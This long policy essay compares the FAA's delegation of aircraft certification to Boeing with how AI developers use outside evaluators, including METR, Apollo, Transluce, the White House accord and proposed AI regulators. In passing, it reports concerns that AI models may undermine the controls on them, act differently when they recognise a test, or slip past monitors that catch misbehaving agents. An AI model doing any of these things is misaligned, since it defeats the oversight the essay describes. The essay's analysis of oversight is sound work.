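The second case concerns the 787 Dreamliner, whose wings contain fuel and conduct electricity poorly. Boeing originally put copper foil on part of each wing to spread the current from a lightning strike, but in 2018 it decided that the foil was unnecessary. It built about 40 sets of wings without foil before it sought approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA management reversed the decision.

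One FAA official thought this was a way of gaming the system, because managers would find it hard to refuse once Boeing stood to lose millions of dollars on finished wings. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, saw nothing wrong with it. He argued that manufacturers could build what they liked at their own financial risk but couldn't deliver it without approval. He was right about the rule, and Boeing delivered none of these aircraft before approval. But the official's worry applies equally to early advice. Reviewers would also find it harder to refuse a drug company that had spent two years on a trial they suggested.

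The committee did not identify an accident that followed from the decision in either of these cases, but failures did follow a decision about the Dreamliner's batteries. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed a steel enclosure to contain battery fires. Managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's certifiers, who approved the batteries without the enclosure. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and then required a steel container with a vent to the outside. This is unusually good evidence because the colleague's advice came before the failures and the FAA later adopted it.

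The committee attributed the FAA's poor oversight to regulatory capture, which is hard to prove under Carpenter and Moss's test. In the lightning case, the timing of the appeal makes it plausible that Boeing caused the reversal, but it doesn't indicate that the new wings were unsafe. In the rudder case, the FAA's own experts provided a standard for judging the public interest, but the committee described the managers' decision in more detail than anything Boeing did to obtain it. Together, the cases make capture more believable than most examples in this literature do, but neither proves it.

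The committee was also looking for failures after a disaster, and its report came from one party's staff. But in 2020 the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, drew on information from 57 whistleblowers and found a similar pattern of FAA managers favouring the airlines and undermining front-line inspectors.

### What FAA staff thought

Between October 2019 and February 2020, the non-profit research organisation Mitre surveyed the FAA's aviation safety staff. It invited all 7,147 of them, including many who didn't certify aircraft, and 1,814 (25%) responded. It also interviewed 17 executives and labour leaders and held 25 focus groups. Mitre asked whether staff felt able to report safety problems, whether managers acted on them, and whether industry influenced decisions.

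| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| My front-line manager supports safety | 71% |
| I am comfortable reporting safety concerns | 69% |
| External pressure gets in the way of safety decisions (certification service only) | 56% |
| We don't have enough people and resources for safety | 52% |
| The FAA doesn't make data-driven safety decisions regardless of external pressure | 49% |
| The FAA doesn't delegate certification work appropriately | 43% |

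The last figure may include people who thought the FAA delegated the wrong tasks, or even too few, although the House committee's summary described it as the share who believed the agency delegated too much. Most of them probably did believe that, because focus groups expressed a general concern that the FAA had given industry too much authority.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. About 780 respondents doubted that delegation was appropriate. The share of all staff with such doubts could be anywhere from 11%, if nobody who didn't respond shared them, to about 86%, if everyone who didn't respond did. Neither extreme is likely, but staff who were angry about the 737 MAX may have been more eager to respond, and the survey took place while the aircraft was grounded and the FAA was under intense criticism.

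A staff survey can show that many experts distrust their managers, but not whether the managers were wrong. The distrust matters in itself because people who expect to lose an argument may stop raising problems. FAA engineers also have a professional interest in keeping work that delegation would give to others, but they see more of how Boeing and the FAA deal with each other than almost any outsider. FlightGlobal reported that some of them said industry could overpower FAA staff in meetings and would go to senior leaders or Congress when staff stood in the way of production deadlines.

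Some of these worries predate the crashes, so they don't come from hindsight. In February 2017, the unions PASS, NATCA and AFSCME published the *Aircraft Certification “Transformation” Pre-Decisional Involvement Report*, which criticised a plan to cut the FAA's direct involvement from about 40% to 15% of its certification resources. The unions thought that audits after certification were unlikely to catch unsafe designs. The FAA reorganised its certification service that July, four months after it had certified the 737 MAX, so the reorganisation can't explain what went wrong with MCAS.

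### The case for delegation

After the second 737 MAX crash, the US transportation secretary appointed independent aviation experts to examine how the FAA certifies aircraft. In its *Official Report*, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process (2020) found the system effective. It called delegation "solidly established, well controlled" and warned against dismantling it. It also concluded that the FAA had acted appropriately in choosing which parts of the 737 MAX to check itself.

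The special committee also disputed the common claim that the FAA simply let Boeing approve MCAS. The FAA had kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years and delegated it only after long discussion of the design. FAA test pilots had flown with the software. This evidence weakens the claim, though the House committee would answer that a long review is of little use if the reviewers don't learn about the redesign.

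The special committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory" and didn't try to find fault. People may speak more freely under that approach, but it was less likely to uncover what a company wanted to hide. The House committee obtained Boeing's internal emails, so it is the better source on what Boeing withheld, while the special committee is more useful on how certification normally works.

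The strongest evidence for delegation is the safety record. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019, and the FAA was delegating work throughout. But 1996 is a poor baseline, because the explosion of TWA Flight 800 alone killed 230 people. The 2019 figure excludes both 737 MAX crashes, which happened that fiscal year, because the airlines were foreign. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control contributed to the decline, so the record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but not that delegation caused the decline.

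The practical argument for delegation is that the FAA couldn't do all the work itself. Between 2013 and 2017 it issued more than 4,000 certificates for modifications to existing aircraft designs, along with thousands of other approvals, while monitoring American-designed aircraft around the world. Manufacturers' engineers know their products better than any outsider, and other countries' regulators delegate work for the same reason. If the FAA took back all the delegated work, it would have to hire many more engineers or accept long delays.

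But the shortage also makes delegation riskier, because an agency with too few engineers to check designs may also have too few to oversee the company staff who check them. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA lacked a good way to work out how many staff this oversight needed, and that the problems the FAA identified often concerned paperwork rather than serious safety risks. The special committee itself recommended recruiting more staff and addressing undue pressure within company units.

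The special committee also defended a privilege of established manufacturers. Boeing could certify the 737 MAX as a change to its 1967 design, so the FAA concentrated on what was new. The agency also excused Boeing from installing a modern crew-alerting system, partly because of the cost. A newcomer can't use this route because it has no old design to amend. All the experts the committee consulted said that a completely new certificate wouldn't have made the aircraft safer. Even so, the committee wanted more attention to how a change affects the rest of an aircraft and to the combined effect of many small changes over the years.

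### The 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law with bipartisan support on 27 December 2020, kept delegation but changed its terms. The main change requires the FAA to approve each company certifier individually, so a manufacturer can no longer fill its unit largely on its own. The FAA must also assign safety advisers who communicate directly with the certifiers. The Senate Commerce Committee staff's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) described both requirements as safeguards from the older system.

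The Act created civil penalties for employees who interfere with oversight work or fail to disclose safety-critical information (letter from Senator Grassley's office to the FAA, 2024). The disclosure rule addresses the excuse that nobody had to report the simulator test. The Act also made it harder for FAA managers to overrule their technical experts arbitrarily at a manufacturer's request, and gave manufacturers' employees the kind of whistleblower protection that airline staff already had.

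Another rule bars the FAA's own staff from receiving bonuses or other financial rewards for meeting manufacturers' certification schedules or quotas. An official with such a bonus would lose money by asking for another month of tests. The rule removes that conflict but not other reasons to hurry, such as a call from a senior manager or a member of Congress. Congress took a different approach with medicines, where user-fee agreements commit the FDA as an agency to deadlines.

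The Act also bars the FAA from delegating certification of a safety-critical feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. If it had checked the four-second assumption for MCAS, it might have asked for evidence and learned about the ten-second test.

Congress gave the FAA more control over who becomes a certifier, but the manufacturer still pays certifiers and decides their raises and promotions. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that left less room for interference. The panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

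The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. Earlier that year, the inspector general had counted 25 engineers and technical project managers in the office that oversaw Boeing's 1,500 certifiers, almost the same number as before the law. But the FAA later built a new staff survey to meet one of the Act's requirements. *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey* (Worthington, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes that survey.

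### Boeing's powers in 2025 and 2026

Boeing's certifiers used to inspect each finished aircraft and issue its airworthiness certificate, a delegated power separate from design approval. After the crashes, the FAA took over this job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of problems with production quality.

The FAA had taken over issuing certificates from Boeing, but this didn't prevent the next failure. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. Boeing had received the fuselage in August 2023, after the FAA took over. A government inspector at the end of the production line has no loyalty to Boeing but can still miss a fault hidden behind a cabin wall. When the FAA examined how Boeing was building the 737 MAX, the company failed 33 of 89 product audits.

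Pressure on company certifiers also continued after the reform. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, the FAA said, a Boeing employee pressed a certifier to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the certifier had found that the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

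The same month, the FAA began to return the inspections to Boeing, and the two issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both aircraft from the following week (AP, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026). The agency said that its findings and Boeing's had been similar, and that its inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reported that the decision followed an eight-month safety review.

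The FAA has kept other controls. It capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month after the door panel came off, and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026. In November, Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line (Johnsson and Ostrower 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

The alternating weeks were close to a fair experiment, since the same factories presumably produced much the same aircraft whichever side inspected them. Similar findings are some evidence that Boeing's inspectors weren't more lenient than the government's. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the results and that the company would regain its powers if they matched. The FAA could find out whether the inspections are still as strict as they were during the comparison by making unannounced backchecks, as in Gujarat, on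 a random sample of the aircraft that Boeing now certifies.

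## How AI developers and their evaluators work together now

The FAA can delegate inspection powers to Boeing and take them back. Outside evaluators at AI companies have less power than the FAA, because the company decides whether to give them access and can later withdraw it. A developer in the United States doesn't need anyone's approval to release a model, so an evaluator can criticise a release but can't prevent it.

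### Testing by governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, both taxpayer-funded government bodies, test advanced models before release. No rule required developers to take part, as Hersey noted in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025), but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all did. Hersey saw their participation as part of an effort to avoid strict rules. That may be right, though a test can be useful whatever the company's reason for agreeing to it.

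OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. Testing early versions leaves time to fix what the assessors find, which is also why drug companies seek advice before a trial begins.

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The FDA's drug reviews, by comparison, take months and often follow years of advice to the developer.

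The European Union has more power over developers. Its AI Act requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and many of them have signed a code of practice that sets out how. Signatories send the EU's AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time they put it on the market. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, whom they choose themselves, unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they have searched and can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under both the AI Act and a Californian law on catastrophic risks.

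### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

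1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines with the White House on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too.

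The accord is not law, although Trump called it morally binding. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

It could also sign that contract with almost anyone. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. Desai runs a business that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter standards, but the criticism is fair.

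If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will look a lot like the old one in Gujarat, which produced many false reports of compliance. The board committee is a partial safeguard, because managers would find it harder to suppress a bad report that also went to directors who really were independent.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September, before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work there. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help criminals or reveal commercial secrets, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report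 their conclusions.

Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reports that METR's team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague. The article also says that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports but can still require METR to remove information in certain predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell the public that it has removed something and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

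Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them. A middle tier of evaluators has more access than SecureBio and can publish without approval.

METR is funded by donations. Its *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies also give it free access to their models. If Anthropic ended this arrangement, METR would lose no fees, so it doesn't face the pressure that Gujarat's auditors did, but it would lose the access it needs to do its work.

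Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiners home, and their agency can order the bank to change what it does, while METR has neither that protection nor that power. Even with these advantages, bank examiners may not stay independent. New York Fed staff told David Beim how quickly their colleagues came to side with the banks.

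### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four outside bodies:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
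- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is doing so mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

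| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| Payment from the company | None for METR's autumn assessment; free use of models | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | A handful of models and selected documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
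| What the company can remove from reports | Information in categories defined in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Can the evaluator stop a release? | No | No |

OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish those results.

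Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take complaints there. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release over safety concerns. However, the committee belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so this arrangement falls short of a regulator's veto.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose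 the refusal.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. In OpenAI's defence, it acted voluntarily and picked capable evaluators, and a pilot can be a sensible first step. It should be clearer in 2027 whether this was one.

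Goodfire's role is the furthest from independent review, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it evaluates has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, though refusing that much money suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

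### What METR has said about Anthropic

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. These reviews are the best record so far of how an evaluator treats a company it depends on for access.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting have been critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, then looked at the danger of models acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out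 misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

METR's sharpest disagreement with Anthropic was about how much AI had sped up the company's research. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup but put it at less than double. It was less sure in the confidential version, where it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

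METR's staff then made their own estimate by interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and analysing internal data between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

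Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. METR's review may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone can't prove it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic did use its right to redact this time, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

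Anthropic could redact any non-public information in that assessment, which seems broader than the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. This may be because the work began in August, before the announcement. METR's next few reports should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

Closer access may also mean that the public sees less. For the October review, METR read only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company removed nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw far more, but much of the most important information had to stay secret. Drug companies have trade secrets too, but the FDA sees the full data and decides whether to approve the drug, while METR sees Anthropic's data but has no say in the decision.

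### Is METR independent?

METR's criticisms are evidence against the charge that it approves whatever Anthropic writes, but they don't rule out a milder bias. In both of its autumn reviews, METR agreed with the company that the risk was low, and outsiders can't check how close it came to disagreeing.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic could revoke any authority it has, and its personal ties would disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Kwak thought these conditions made bank regulators adopt bankers' views. They make bias more likely but don't show that it changed any particular finding, and because METR has disclosed them, readers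 can at least take them into account.

METR's history raises a different concern, closer to reviewer commitment. In 2023 it promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. OpenAI credits METR in its framework with introducing the idea. METR now reviews how companies assess risk under policies of this kind. It has been willing to call a company's report inadequate, but concluding that the whole approach had failed might be more awkward.

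The shortage of experts makes such overlaps hard to avoid, as the EMA argued about medicines. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It says it also partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR had a blind spot, several of the bodies that might notice it could have the same one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

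The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. An outsider can't tell which happened without seeing the messages.

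The episode could affect evaluations whoever is right. An OpenAI engineer who is worried about a model may now be more hesitant to tell a visitor from METR or Apollo. If so, the evaluator wouldn't know what it had missed, and readers couldn't tell from its report that anything was missing. The rule that Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation to publish what employees say could have a similar effect, although it also protects OpenAI from careless remarks. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilots' conditions unacceptable.

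OpenAI and METR kept working together. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff members and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving AI agents. The following month, METR became one of the four embedded assessors.

### Who takes part, and what it costs

The other four companies that signed the accord, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have promised an external auditor, which may turn out to mean much less than an embedded team. Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI have all tried out risk assessments with METR. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and then approved what confidential information it could disclose. Microsoft has a testing agreement with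 CAISI but did not sign the accord. Neither did Amazon or any Chinese or European developer.

These arrangements take little of anyone's time compared with licensing a reactor. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is

2.5 × 11 × 40 = 1,100 hours

The NRC's fee caps imply about 90,700 staff hours for certifying a new reactor design, more than 80 times the hours METR spent. At the NRC's standard rate of $337 an hour, METR's time would have cost about $370,000. Apollo's six people would work around 4,000 hours at OpenAI over four months if all of them were there full time.

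The developer also has to supply computing power, desks and the time of the employees whom evaluators interview. The risk of a leak is perhaps its largest burden. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second, attackers probed its systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached, but a developer would want to be sure of that before sharing its most valuable secrets.

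So far, incumbent advantage looks different in AI than in medicine or nuclear power. Donors pay for much of the evaluation work, so a start-up might not need much money to take part. It would need the attention of a handful of evaluators, who have good reason to spend their time on the most powerful models. A start-up that isn't evaluated can still release its models. If anything, the large developers carry a burden that their smaller rivals avoid.

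That could change if business customers insist on audited models, or if Congress turns the accord into law. The accord mentions that possibility, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. In either case, six large companies would have helped write rules that everyone else had to follow, much as one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested. Desai warns that smaller developers can't take part if audits become too expensive. But lighter rules for less capable models would avoid much of the problem, and the accord is aimed at the most advanced ones.

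### How AI differs from reactors and drugs

AI developers release new models every few months. Between 9 June and 22 September 2026, METR published summaries of pre-release tests on three models from two companies. METR (2026) ran one of them, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks through an ordinary remote connection, with a little extra information from Anthropic. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and the tests were too easy to find the limit of its abilities. METR still judged, partly from past trends, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

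A deeper assessment takes longer than the gap between some releases. When METR gave its verdict in November on the models Anthropic had in mid-July, it had already tested a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5. One solution is to assess the company rather than each model. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated at intervals, regardless of what the companies are about to release. This is more like inspecting a factory than reviewing a drug application, so studies of inspectors who return to the same plants may be a better guide to the risks of this approach than the evidence on drug reviewers.

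The most important moment can come before release. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a new drug on people, but an AI developer can put a model to work on its own systems as soon as the model is trained. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late for some of the worst risks. The model could misbehave inside the company months earlier, and it might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo points to an incident earlier in 2026, involving OpenAI's AI agents and the AI company Hugging Face, that arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator at more companies, but the incident does support the argument.

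AI evaluators do not issue licences, so any leniency would have to appear in their reports, as softer wording or a question they chose not to pursue. This would be much harder to detect than leniency at the FDA, where a reviewer who has become too attached to a drug can approve it. Researchers can count drug approvals and recalls.

Depending on a developer for access could make an evaluator lenient, just as fondness could. When the NRC refused Oklo's application in 2022, it did not risk being shut out of Oklo's next review. Transluce hopes for broader access to OpenAI in 2027, and it knows that OpenAI will read its first report before deciding whether to grant it. Transluce has said it will publish every request for access it made and whether OpenAI agreed, so the public would at least be able to see a refusal.

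## Ways to keep AI reviewers independent and early engagement open to small firms

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to go easy on it. In 2026 several people proposed arrangements that would depend less on the company's goodwill. The proposals differ mainly in who would pay the evaluators and whether anyone could stop a release.

### A self-regulator that the industry pays for

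Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July. He proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerages. The brokerages pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Under Demis Hassabis's proposal, the AI body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as "frontier-class". Developers would at first volunteer these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, the models would have to pass them before release in the United States. Developers would help to design the early tests, and the body would later write its own and keep them secret. Less capable models, such as those from most start-ups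 and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

Most of the criticism concerns FINRA's funding. In 2024 FINRA received $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its member firms, about 59% of its operating revenue, according to techtrenches.dev's *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. The same essay cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only 18 investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, relays a similar complaint from SLCG, a consulting firm. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it.

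Few sanctions could also mean few offences. SLCG isn't a neutral judge, because it advises law firms that bring securities cases. FINRA's record is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that industry money made it lenient.

An AI version of FINRA would depend more on each firm that paid for it. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk angering one of them. If six AI companies shared the cost equally, each would supply about 17% of the budget, and an angry company could seriously damage the organization by leaving.

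Hassabis wants the testing body to take industry money because testing needs expensive computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. techtrenches.dev replies that Congress could pay for both, and that the body should write its own secret tests from the first day. Kahn reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio saw the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a precise plan for making them compulsory.

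### A government power to block releases

A month earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a stricter system modeled on the FAA. An outside body would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

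Amodei leaves open whether a federal agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government would do the testing, although people often describe his plan as one for a federal agency. Using private organisations would resemble the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that the testers wouldn't be the developer's employees. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the company's detailed proposal, says that developers should "engage" at least one qualified evaluator. If that means developers would choose and pay the evaluator, the plan keeps the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

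David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called this kind of agency "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted that models would wait in long queues while China's developers faced no such delay. He preferred Hassabis's plan to direct government regulation.

The power to block releases also creates a danger of political favouritism, and Amodei asks for protection against it. In June 2026, for example, the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, Axios reports. The company had no established rules to follow. A law with published tests and a right of appeal could give developers more protection than they have now.

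### Separate jobs and separate money

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, accept that a body like FINRA could work but want to divide its functions. They published their plan through the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and two of them have held senior AI posts in the US government. They would split the work three ways:

- Standard-setters would decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no money from AI companies.
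- Engineers would build shared testing tools, which the industry would pay for.
- Public-interest institutions would evaluate the models. One example is a pairing of RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group.

This plan deals with the worst conflict of interest, in which companies pay the people who decide what counts as passing, but it leaves the source of the neutral money unspecified. It also ties companies' multiyear funding to guaranteed access, so evaluators would probably still depend partly on industry money, though a company couldn't easily withdraw it after a bad report.

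Nguyen and colleagues admit that nobody has yet done this kind of evaluation at scale and the science of measuring AI risks is immature. They therefore propose certifying a company's testing and monitoring rather than the state of a single model at one point in time. Shared tools could help small developers, who might otherwise have to build their own.

### What became of the plans

Within a week of Hassabis's proposal, the White House was considering a similar regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials then circulated a draft executive order, which The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the order's failure to weak support inside the administration. 李, in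 *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

By late September the three companies were planning to do so without government oversight. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. They hadn't decided whether it would test models itself.

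This version drops the federal supervision that Hassabis proposed. FINRA's critics think the organization is too soft even though the SEC can overrule it, and nobody could overrule the new authority. In a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, Steele (2026) supports at most a narrow role for self-regulators, alongside public oversight.

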